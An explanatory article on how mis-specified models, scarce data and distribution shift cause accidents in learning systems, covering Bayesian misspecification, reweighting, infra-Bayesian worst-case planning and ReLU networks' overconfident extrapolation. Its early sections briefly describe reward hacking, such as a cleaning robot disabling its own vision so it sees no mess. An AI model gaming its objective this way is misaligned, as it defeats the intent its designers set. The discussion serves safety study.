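# Extrapolating from limited training data and inadequate models: how mis-specified models cause unsafe behaviour in learning systems

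## What is an accident caused by a wrong model?

A learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a system can do harm because somebody misuses it or because its designers gave it the wrong goal. In an accident caused by a wrong model, the system has the right goal but does harm because its computations rely on a false estimate of the facts. For example, a delivery robot might have the goal of bringing parcels quickly without damaging anything. If every flat surface in its data was solid ground, it may treat a frozen pond as solid ground too, drive onto it and fall through the ice.

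### Training, policy and model

Training is the process in which a system learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeatedly adjusting the program's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it comes to recognise patterns and perform tasks. The adjustments are meant to maximise an objective, the system's formal goal. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the objective is a reward, a signal that is positive for desirable outputs and negative for undesirable ones. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. A cleaning robot's policy might be to fetch the mop whenever its camera shows liquid on the floor.

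The policy relies on a model of the world, which is an account of how things are and what the system's actions will cause. (In news reports, "AI model" usually means the program itself. Here "model" has its older sense, as in a model of the weather.) Some systems contain such a model as a separate part and use it to plan. They compute which future each sequence of actions would lead to, then take the sequence with the highest predicted reward. Other systems have no separate model, and their assumptions about the world are built into the policy, which works for as long as the regularities of the training data continue to hold.

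Either way, the system has to go beyond its data. A robot that has mopped four hundred spills still has to make a prediction about the next one. This is a small step if the new spill resembles the old ones. But if the new spill is acid and the data contain only coffee spills, the robot extrapolates, meaning it applies what it learned to a situation that its training data do not cover.

### The division of 2016

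In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list wrong models as one of several causes of accidents. They define an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong, and illustrate each kind with the same fictional office-cleaning robot.

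Some accidents happen because the designer specified the wrong formal objective, and maximising it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over, because nothing in the objective concerns vases. If it earns reward for an environment free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none. Amodei and colleagues classify the first as a negative side effect and the second as reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of an objective but not its intent.

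In other accidents the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluation is too difficult to do often. The robot should throw out things that belong to nobody and put aside things that somebody may miss, so it should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone. The people in the office could settle every doubtful case, but they will not answer a question about each object on the floor. Training therefore has to rely on signals that are easier to get, such as visible dirt or whether the user seems happy, which only roughly track what the designer cares about. This difficulty is called scalable oversight in the 2016 paper.

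An accident is caused by a wrong model when the designer specified the correct formal objective but the system causes harm because its decisions rest on "insufficient or poorly curated training data or an insufficiently expressive model". For example, a cleaning robot may have learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals are useful, and go on to use them in an office. It might also try to wash the office pets with soap because it has never encountered pets before. Amodei and colleagues also include harm from exploration, in which a system tries actions to learn their effects. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

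### The perfect-beliefs test

On this account, faulty-belief accidents differ from others in that the system would have behaved correctly with perfect beliefs. One can test for this by imagining the system with the same objective, but with everything it assumes about the world replaced by the truth, and asking whether the harm would disappear.

A more accurate model would prevent the accident with the wet mop. A robot that correctly predicts the short circuit, and whose objective counts a short circuit as bad, keeps the mop away from the outlet. (A robot that already knew the effect of every action would have no reason to explore.) A more accurate model would not prevent the accident with the vase, because the robot can foresee exactly how the vase will fall and break and still take the same path, since the breakage doesn't reduce its reward. For the robot that disables its own vision, a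 more accurate model would, if anything, make things worse, because a robot that better understands how its reward works can find the trick more easily.

To apply this test, we need to know what the robot's objective contained. Washing a dog with soap counts as a faulty-belief accident only if the objective already includes the dog's welfare. If the reward just counts clean surfaces, a robot that knew everything about dogs would still wash the dog, and the accident, like the one with the vase, would come from the objective. Amodei and colleagues stipulate a correct objective, but people investigating a real accident would have to establish whether the objective was correct.

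Perfect beliefs are also a stronger condition than unlimited data. The paper defines wrong-objective accidents by what happens with "infinite data" and faulty-belief accidents by what would happen with perfect beliefs. These conditions differ because unlimited data from factory floors would still contain no pets, and because some systems could not represent the truth even if the data showed it.

### Three sources of faulty belief

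The paper groups together three different defects: insufficient data, poorly curated data and insufficiently expressive models. A hypothetical ice-cream seller, who keeps notes to forecast each day's sales from the temperature, shows how they differ.

In the first week, the stallholder has notes on only three days, and on one of them a coach party happened to stop at her stall. Her forecast now gives far too much weight to that day's temperature. She has so little data that her beliefs depend too much on which days she happened to see, and more days of the same sort would correct the error.

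By September she has notes on a whole summer, so the coach party no longer matters. She has plenty of notes, but none are from winter, and she uses them to order stock for January.

Finally, suppose she has twenty years of notes from every season, but her forecasting rule always adds the same number of cones for each extra degree. Real sales rise until the day gets very hot, then fall because people stay indoors. No choice of that number lets the rule fit both the rise and the fall. The set of all models a system can learn is its model class, and hers contains only straight lines, so it does not include the true curve. A model is mis-specified when its class does not contain the true process, and no amount of data can make such a model right everywhere.

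Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show where scarce data and a defective class enter the mathematics. Let f(x) be the best possible prediction for a case x, the one that somebody with full knowledge of the probabilities would make. Let h be the best member of the model class, meaning the one with the smallest expected loss (the average penalty for errors) over all the cases that the world supplies. The system cannot compute that average, because it sees only N examples. It picks the member with the smallest average loss on those N examples; call this member ĥ. For a numerical prediction the error then splits into two parts:

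ĥ(x) − f(x) = [ĥ(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − f(x)]

The difference between ĥ and h comes from scarce data, and it vanishes as N grows if the learning method is well behaved. More data does not reduce the difference between h and f, because that difference comes from the model class. Even f will sometimes mispredict sales, since two days with the same temperature can have different sales.

Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other. A rich model class, such as that of large neural networks, can come so close to the truth that Hüllermeier and Waegeman regard the difference between h and f as negligible. But a rich class also contains more candidates to rule out, so the difference between ĥ and h tends to be large when data are sparse.

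The split holds only while the cases in use come from the same source as the examples, and for the September seller they do not. The mix of situations behind a system's training data is its training distribution, and a difference between that mix and the situations in use is a distribution shift (p_train ≠ p_test). The examples may have misrepresented the world from the start. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that learns chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. The world may also change afterwards. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, as when winter temperatures arrive but people's taste for ice cream at any given temperature stays the same.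 In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when a rival opens across the street and a warm day brings fewer customers than before. In a label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms remain the same.

All of these can add up in one system. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) divides the total error into the gap between the learned predictor and the best approximation in its class, the gap between that approximation and the source of the training data, and the gap between that source and the task in use.

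### Ignorance and chance

A false belief does less damage if the system treats it as doubtful. That requires distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world itself, as with the toss of a fair coin, and no further information would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure of the answer, but can find it in a dictionary.

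A single probability does not show which sort of uncertainty a system has. A system that knows a coin is fair assigns heads a probability of ½. A system that knows nothing about the coin, and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely, averages over the biases and also gets ½. The difference does not matter for a bet on one toss, but it matters a good deal if the system could postpone its decision or look for more information first.

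Whether an unexplained outcome counts as ignorance or chance depends on what the system can observe. The seller may put slow sales on a hot day down to chance, until she starts recording school holidays and finds that they explain half of the variation she had attributed to chance.

A system's uncertainty often does not rise when its model is wrong. Amodei and colleagues point out that when the cases in use differ from the training distribution, a system may perform badly and also wrongly assume that it performs well. Their example is a system that overloads a power grid because it incorrectly but confidently perceives that some region is short of power. Such a system lacks calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about a fifth of those days.

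A narrow model class can by itself make a learner confident. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a learner that has to draw a rectangle around the positive points on a plane and leave out the negative ones. If the class contains only upright rectangles, every rectangle that fits the data may agree about a new point, which leaves the learner certain about it. If the class also includes tilted rectangles, some that fit the same data may contain the point while others exclude it. The learner's certainty therefore came from assuming that the rectangle is upright, and it is justified only if that assumption is. A learner normally can't measure this risk, because it assumes its model class is valid when it computes its uncertainty.

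### A border that is not sharp

The 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues places harm from "bad extrapolations from limited samples" among the accidents in which the objective takes too many resources to check. This fits awkwardly with the paper's own division of accidents, because the phrase sounds like a description of a faulty belief.

Suppose the robot has asked about fifty of the stray objects on the office floor and learned from the answers that paper is rubbish and electronics are not. It then finds a napkin with the only copy of somebody's design sketched on it, and throws it away. Like the ice-cream seller, the robot has extrapolated from little data, but its error is about what people want it to do. Amodei and colleagues use the term "faulty beliefs" only for errors about everything else, such as floors, chemicals and power lines.

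Whether the napkin accident passes the perfect-beliefs test therefore depends on whether "beliefs" includes beliefs about the owner's wishes. If it does, a robot with perfect beliefs would have kept the napkin, and the accident has the same form as the one with the pets. If the owner's wishes belong to the objective instead, the robot was maximising a poor approximation of the right goal, and the accident is closer to the one with the vase. The paper leans towards this second reading at one point, where it lists scalable oversight "to a lesser extent" among the problems of a wrong objective. Later work has redrawn the categories. For example, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, ask whether the system knew that its action would cause harm.

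The explanation of the napkin error is much the same whichever heading it is filed under. The robot had fifty answers, none of them about drawings, and it treated the fifty-first object as if those answers were enough to decide what to do with it.

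## Why does more data not correct a model that cannot fit the truth?

The ice-cream seller who can only draw straight lines through her sales figures would still be wrong after a hundred years of notes. A numerical example shows the same problem. Suppose a car's computer has to learn the distance d that the car needs to stop. The true distance is 0.07v² metres, where v is the speed in metres per second, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. The computer can learn only straight lines, d = av + b.

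Its engineers record stops from speeds spread evenly between 5 and 10 m/s (18 to 36 km/h). The line with the smallest average squared error over this range is

d = 1.05v − 3.79

Between 5 and 10 m/s this line is wrong by at most 0.3 m, so a test at those speeds would not reveal a problem. At 30 m/s, which is motorway speed, it predicts 28 m, but the car needs 63 m.

A million further stops from the same speeds would leave the prediction at 28 m. Stops from 20 to 30 m/s would change it, because the best line for that range is about 3.5v − 43, which is accurate to within 1.2 m over those speeds. But at 10 m/s the new line gives a braking distance of −8 m. The fitting worked correctly in both cases, since the computer found the best straight line for its data, but which line is best depends on the speeds in that data.

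### The nearest wrong answer

Real stops vary a little even from the same speed, so a model has to give probabilities rather than a single number. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of outcome y in situation x, and let q_θ(y|x) be the probability that a candidate model gives it. The symbol θ stands for the candidate's adjustable numbers, which for the car are the slope, the intercept and the amount of scatter around the line. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly q stands in for p:

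D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if q gives zero probability to something that does happen.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a small example of a learner whose model class contains only two coins, one that lands heads 20 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. If the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, both models are wrong. The divergence from the real coin is 0.38 for the 20 per cent model and 0.10 for the 80 per cent model.

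A Bayesian learner starts by giving each candidate a prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. These updated probabilities form the posterior. Each observation y therefore multiplies the odds of candidate θ against candidate θ′ by q_θ(y)/q_θ′(y). Over many observations, the logarithm of this factor averages D(p ‖ q_θ′) − D(p ‖ q_θ), so the odds in favour of the closer candidate grow exponentially. For the coin, the difference is 0.28 per toss. After 100 typical tosses, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the 80 per cent coin, although the real coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time.

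The same reasoning gives the general rule. As data accumulate, learning settles on

θ* = the θ that minimises E_{x ~ p_train} [ D( p(·|x) ‖ q_θ(·|x) ) ]

where E means an average over the situations in the training distribution. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the subject, credits the result for Bayesian learners to a 1966 paper by Berk and to later work by Kleijn and van der Vaart. If the model describes the scatter as a bell curve of constant width, the candidate with the least divergence is also the one with the least squared error, so for the car the rule gives back the line 1.05v − 3.79.

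The important part of the formula is p_train, the mix of situations in the training data. If the class contains the truth, one member has zero divergence in every situation, and learning selects it under any mix varied enough to identify it. Otherwise, every member is wrong in some situation, so learning accepts larger errors in some situations to reduce errors in others, and p_train determines how much each situation counts. Speeds that never occur in the data have zero weight, so an error of 35 m at 30 m/s has no effect on which member is selected.

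*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents. In its version, the weights come from how often the agent takes each action, so the agent's own behaviour helps determine which wrong model it ends up with. The paper's practical test for mis-specification is whether, for some action, even the best-fitting model in the class has a divergence above zero. This condition is sufficient for mis-specification but not necessary. The test would miss the car's mis-specification, because for any single speed some straight line gives exactly the right braking distance, even though no line does so for all speeds at once.

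Jewson points out that KL divergence is very sensitive to outliers. Any observation to which a model assigned almost no probability adds an enormous penalty, so removing one such observation can change the answer a great deal. Statisticians have therefore proposed other ways to measure which model is nearest to the truth. When the class contains the truth, many of these lead to the same answer as KL divergence but need more data to reach it. When it does not, they lead to different wrong answers, some of which work better. The choice hardly matters for the car. The line that minimises the average squared error between 5 and 10 m/s predicts 27.7 m at 30 m/s, and the line that minimises the largest error predicts 27.8 m.

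### Growing certainty

A learner that is badly wrong about high speeds can still slow down if its predictions there carry enough uncertainty. To see whether the car's computer would report that uncertainty, suppose the measured distances scatter around the true curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, and that the computer starts with a weak prior over the line. The true average braking distance at 30 m/s is 63 m. After 100 stops from 5 to 10 m/s, the computer's 95 per cent interval for it is 27.7 ± 1.6 m. The interval narrows to ± 0.16 m after 10,000 stops and ± 0.016 m after a million, but its centre stays at 27.7 m.

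These intervals are calculated correctly, but they measure only the uncertainty about which straight line is best, assuming that some straight line is right. More data does settle which line is best, but the intervals don't include any uncertainty about whether braking distance follows a straight line at all.

The intervals can also understate the uncertainty about the best line. According to Jewson, the posterior of a mis-specified model still approaches a bell curve centred on θ*, but its width generally does not match how much the estimate would vary between fresh datasets. Suppose the class also fixes the scatter at half a metre when it is really one metre. The intervals are then half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95 per cent interval has only about a 67 per cent chance of containing the best line's prediction. This holds for a hundred stops and for a million. Jewson contrasts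 this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data come in.

Suppose the learner has the same two-member coin class but the real coin is fair, so that the 20 per cent and 80 per cent models are equally bad. After 10,000 tosses, the learner will more often than not be almost certain of one of them, because the numbers of heads and tails will more often than not differ by at least 50. Each extra head multiplies the odds for the 80 per cent model by four, and each extra tail divides them by four, so a surplus of 50 heads gives odds of about 10³⁰ to one for that model.

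### When learning does not reach even the nearest answer

The rule about θ* holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the data have stable long-run averages. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes a learner that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). If the real sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, the estimate goes to 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best that the model class allows. If the sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the estimate swings forever between roughly 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each run, the learner gives about 2/3 probability to the side that will not appear at all in the next run.

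A more surprising failure can occur even when the data are stable. Grünwald and van Ommen ran simulations in which the model class contains the true curve and is wrong only about the scatter. In their simplest set-up, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input x is a random number between −1 and 1, and the output y is pure noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The true curve is therefore a flat line at zero, and about half of the points lie exactly on it. The Bayesian learner averages over polynomials of every degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the scatter is the same everywhere, although the points at (0, 0) have none.

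With 100 data points, the learner fits a wiggly curve when it should fit a flat one. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner on only the noisy points, it did very well. Adding the other fifty points, which lay exactly on the true curve, made its predictions worse.

Part of the reason is that the learner assumes a single level of scatter. The average scatter over all points is half that of the noisy ones, so the learner treats the noisy points as too far from zero to be noise and bends the curve towards them. Grünwald and van Ommen add a subtler explanation. A Bayesian forecast blends many candidates, and a blend of bell curves need not be a bell curve, so the forecast may lie outside the class and closer to the truth than any single member. The posterior can therefore put weight on candidates that are individually bad but give good probabilities in combination. The blend scores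 well on the logarithm of the probability given to each outcome, which Bayesian updating rewards, but badly on squared error, which matters to somebody who needs a single number.

In the main experiments, the output depended on 4 of 50 possible inputs. Up to a sample size of 100, the Bayesian learner's squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class. The learner was also overconfident, with larger errors than it predicted. When the scatter really was constant, the learner performed excellently on every measure.

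Their repair is an exponent η, the learning rate, on the data's contribution to Bayes' rule:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × [probability of the data under θ]^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 nothing is learned. Values in between give each observation less weight. The SafeBayes algorithm tries a range of values. For each value, it forecasts every outcome from the earlier ones and adds up the average penalties for single candidates drawn from the posterior. Scoring the candidates individually removes the advantage of blending them. In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and its curve was close to flat. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, and sometimes better. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods did not work, because those methods reward the same blending.

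Grünwald and van Ommen describe their wrong-model data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. The ordinary learner also recovered, but only with much larger samples. More importantly for the car, the repair can only bring a learner back to the best model in its class. With 100 stops, a learning rate of 0.4 would widen the interval at 30 m/s from ±1.6 m to about ±2.5 m, which is still far too narrow to cover an error of 35 m.

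### Reweighting the data

If p_train decides which wrong model wins, one reply is to change it. Each training example gets the weight

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

so that situations which are common in use but rare in the data count for more. In a covariate shift, where only the mix of situations changes, the weighted average error on the training data is an estimate of the average error in use. Learning then settles on the member of the class that is nearest to the truth under p_use.

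Suppose the engineers have 999 stops from 5 to 10 m/s for every stop from 20 to 30 m/s, but half of all stops in use are from the higher range. Without weights, the best line predicts a stopping distance of 31.5 m at 30 m/s. To match the mix of speeds in use, each fast stop should get a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500 and each slow stop a weight of about 0.5. The best line is then 2.35v − 13.9, which predicts 56.5 m at 30 m/s.

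| Speed | True distance | Line from 5–10 m/s | Line from 20–30 m/s | Reweighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.8 m | 1.5 m | −25.7 m | −2.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 7.0 m | 6.7 m | −8.2 m | 9.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 28.0 m | 17.2 m | 26.8 m | 33.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 63.0 m | 27.7 m | 61.8 m | 56.5 m |

This is a large improvement at high speed, bought with larger errors at low speed. The car would still stop 6.5 m too late on the motorway. Reweighting finds a better compromise within the class, but the class still consists of straight lines. (If it contained the true curve, the weights would be pointless, because every weighting would lead to the same curve in the end.)

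The figures in the table also assume unlimited data. A set of 10,000 stops contains about ten fast ones, which together carry half of the total weight, so a single faulty reading among them carries a twentieth of it. The 10,000 weighted stops give about the same statistical precision as 40 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw². If the engineers had recorded no fast stops, as in the original data, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

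Reweighting also assumes that the relation between speed and distance stays the same. If the road is wet and the true braking distance is now 0.14v², no weighting of stops on dry roads will reveal the change. The engineers may know the speeds at which people drive the car, which is enough to compute the weights, but have no measured braking distances from those drives. They then cannot check the assumption. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) describes this as a particular problem for safety, because a system that depends on an untestable assumption can fail without warning.

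### A richer model class

The more natural response is to let the computer learn curves. If the model class includes a v² term, it contains the true process, and data from 5 to 10 m/s are then enough, in principle, to predict the distance at 30 m/s. The number of stops needed depends on what else the class contains. The table gives the typical 95 per cent interval at 30 m/s, again with half a metre of scatter and all stops between 5 and 10 m/s.

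| Model class | 100 stops | 10,000 stops |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 28 ± 1.6 m | 28 ± 0.16 m |
| Lines plus a v² term | 63 ± 27 m | 63 ± 2.7 m |
| Lines plus v² and v³ terms | 63 ± 470 m | 63 ± 47 m |

The centre of each interval will vary from one set of stops to another. The straight lines give the narrowest interval and the only one that excludes the truth. The cubic curves, the widest class, give an interval that includes the truth but is too wide to be useful with 100 stops, because many cubics fit the slow stops about equally well and then diverge outside that range. The problem is worse for large neural networks, which may fit the training data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere.

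The car's engineers also knew which term to add. Without that knowledge, they might have enlarged the model class and still missed the truth, which can be worse than leaving the class unchanged. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of possible inputs from 50 to 100 in their wrong-model experiment, the Bayesian learner needed a much larger sample to recover. The extra inputs made almost no difference when the model was correct.

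The 2016 paper gives a reason why expanding the model class to all computer programs may not solve the problem. A finite amount of data can only select among programs up to a certain length, because there are more long programs than the data can tell apart. (A thousand bits of data can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.) If the shortest program that describes the world is longer than that limit, the learner is in practice choosing from a class that lacks the truth, even though the class nominally includes every program. There may also be no program that describes the world exactly.

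In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Vanessa Kosoy (2020) reach a similar conclusion from the limits of computing power. A learner that acts in the real world is part of that world, along with other systems that may be more complex than it is. It cannot perfectly simulate all of this, so none of the hypotheses it can compute is exactly true.

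A commenter on Gelb's essay, which repeats this argument, objected that a learner can learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to compute it. Suppose a hidden function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected, or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks. But the learner can ask about a network in which every point is connected to every other. The answer is the total number of points for the first function and 1 for the second, so one question is enough to identify the function. A reply to the comment accepts this but calls such cases contrived. The argument depends on whether anybody could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe, which seems very unlikely.

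Richer model classes can still help, because for many purposes an excellent approximation is as good as the truth. Jewson agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties his review describes. He adds that it may take more computing time and make the results harder to interpret, and that even some very complex models may be mis-specified.

### Claiming less

Another response is to make fewer claims, since a complete model will be wrong. In a partially specified model, the modeller specifies some facts about the world and leaves the rest open. Econometricians have developed many methods for such models. One is the method of moments, which chooses parameters so that certain averages in the data match the averages implied by the specified facts.

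For the car, the engineers might claim only that

d = wv² + e, where e averages zero at every speed

They claim nothing about whether the scatter e follows a bell curve or grows with speed. If what they do claim is true, then v²·e also averages zero, and they can find w by solving Σ vᵢ²(dᵢ − wvᵢ²) = 0 over the recorded stops. The answer tends to 0.07 whichever speeds the data come from. This method doesn't assume constant scatter, the false assumption that misled the Bayesian learner in the polynomial experiment. Grünwald and van Ommen similarly found that choosing the learning rate by cross-validation, which tests each forecast on data held out from the fitting, worked well when they scored the forecasts by squared error. It worked terribly when they scored them by log probability, which depends on the whole assumed distribution.

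The remaining claim still has to be true. If the engineers wrote d = wv + b + e and assumed that e averages zero at every speed, they would get the same straight line and the same 28 m as before. The v² in the version that works comes from physics. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, and brakes that apply a constant force remove energy in proportion to distance. The engineers could hardly have learned this from the slow stops, because a straight line fits them so well.

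### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Kosoy introduced in 2020, extends the idea of an incomplete claim from prediction to action. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything that could happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all such hypotheses that share some property. In their example, every other bit of a sequence is 0, and the remaining bits may be anything, including the output of a process far too complex for the learner to compute. The learner can discover the regularity and rely on it without modelling the other bits.

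The learner finds each action's lowest expected reward across the set, then takes the action for which this value is highest. The car's hypothesis might be that the braking distance is kv², with k anywhere between 0.05 and 0.10 and possibly different at each stop. At 30 m/s the distance is then between 45 and 90 m, so the car should keep 90 m clear. It doesn't need to model tyres or road surfaces, as long as k stays within that range.

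Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for learners of this kind. In their framework a model M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of probability distributions over what the learner will observe. The value of the action is

f(a) = the minimum, over the distributions in M(a), of the expected reward

The outcome at each step may follow any distribution in the set, even one chosen adversarially. Regret usually measures how far a learner falls short of the best available policy. Appel and Kosoy instead measure the shortfall from the highest guaranteed value, max f(a), which is an easier standard. Several models can be true at once. If k always lies between 0.06 and 0.08, both that hypothesis and the wider one are true, and a learner with low regret on both must eventually do about as well as the narrower one allows, which for the car means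 a gap of 72 m. For tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy show that total regret over T episodes grows no faster than roughly H√(S³AT), so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the bound.

Worst-case planning is most attractive when something in the world responds to the learner. In Gelb's example, Bob, a Bayesian, can bet on the answer to a yes-or-no question. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, and he gives each answer a probability of ½, so the bet looks favourable. But an opponent who is good at predicting both the answers and Bob's guesses picks which of two questions to ask. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the opponent asks one that he will get wrong. His expected result is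 ¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1, a loss of about 48 cents per round. A learner whose hypothesis includes every way the opponent might choose the question declines to bet, because any bet could lose on average.

The experimental evidence is still limited. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first working implementation. Their main test is a choice between two levers that pay out 70 and 30 per cent of the time. In a risky world, the 70 per cent lever also has some chance of a reward of −1000, while in a safe world it does not. The infra-Bayesian learner treats both worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities.

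When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent. A Bayesian learner that started out believing that only 1 per cent were risky had a rate of 65 per cent, while one with the correct starting belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian learner. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian learner's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian learner with the correct belief. However, the infra-Bayesian learner had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian learner had a catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent.

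This is less of a test of mis-specification than the paper's framing suggests. The failing Bayesian learner had the risky world in its model class but assigned it too low a probability, so Aryal and colleagues tested a bad prior. Experience would normally correct such a prior, but here the experience needed to correct it is the catastrophe itself. The learners also faced the same simple choice repeatedly, with no consequences carrying over from one choice to the next. Aryal and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

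Even with better algorithms, somebody still has to choose the sets, and at least one of them has to be true. On ice the car's k might be 0.5, outside the range from 0.05 to 0.10, and a car that kept 90 m clear would need 450 m. The engineers could widen the range to include ice, but a car that plans for the worst case would then keep 450 m clear at 30 m/s even on a dry road.

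## What do neural networks do outside their training data?

The car's computer failed on the motorway because it could learn only straight lines. A neural network can approximate almost any smooth curve over a limited range, but many such curves fit the slow stops equally well and give different predictions at 30 m/s. The network's prediction at that speed therefore depends on how engineers built and trained it.

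### Straight lines beyond the data

A neural network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a simple function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. A network adds up many of these bent lines, with bends in different places, so its output is a chain of straight pieces. For example, this small hand-made network for the braking distance has bends at 6, 7, 8 and 9 m/s:

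d = 0.77v − 2.10 + 0.14 × [ReLU(v − 6) + ReLU(v − 7) + ReLU(v − 8) + ReLU(v − 9)]

Between 5 and 10 m/s, the network's error is never more than 2 cm. Above 9 m/s its prediction has no more bends, so it continues at its last slope, 1.33 m for each extra metre per second. At 30 m/s it predicts 33.6 m, but the car needs 63 m to stop. Adding units would hardly help, because finer bends between 5 and 10 m/s only bring the last slope closer to the true slope at 10 m/s, which is 1.4, and this raises the prediction to 35 m.

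Every ReLU network has a finite number of bends, so its output must eventually become straight. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that networks trained on various curves became straight almost as soon as the data ended. Straight lines fitted to their outputs beyond the training range always had an R² above 0.99. The paper also proves that, for an idealised two-layer network with infinitely many units and tiny training steps, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a fixed value, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In the paper's experiments, networks of many depths and widths generally failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

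Neural networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear, but only with varied training data. A ReLU network may have a different slope in every direction, so it needs examples in every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, or used only negative values for some inputs, errors outside the training data became much larger. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations are harmful. For example, if every camel in a photo collection stands in a desert, the data contain no examples of camels without sand.

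The choice of unit also affects how well a network extrapolates. A two-layer network whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic function well. A four-layer network of the same units did not, because stacking the layers produces higher powers. The v² term likewise helped the car's computer because it matched the true curve. Xu and colleagues give the same explanation for why some specialised networks extrapolate better. For instance, networks that find shortest paths can handle larger maps than those they trained on if their designers build the right non-linear step into the architecture.

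### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks choose between classes, such as "cat" and "dog", instead of predicting a number. A classifier of this kind computes a score f for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r)

where the sum runs over all classes r. Only the differences between scores matter. Far from the data every score is a straight line, and two straight lines with different slopes move apart forever. Suppose the cat and dog scores start level, and the cat score gains half a point on the dog score with each step away from the data. The probability of "cat" is 88 per cent after 4 steps, 99.3 per cent after 10 and 99.995 per cent after 20, even if the input no longer resembles any animal.

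Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by larger and larger factors makes the predicted probability of some class approach 1. The proof covers most standard ReLU image classifiers. Its main condition is that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes, which is unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the effect appear at larger factors.

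They also multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9 per cent confident of some class, to measure how far from the training data this happens. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Extra training that penalised confidence on noise raised the CIFAR-10 factor to 45.3, but a large enough factor still made the network nearly certain.

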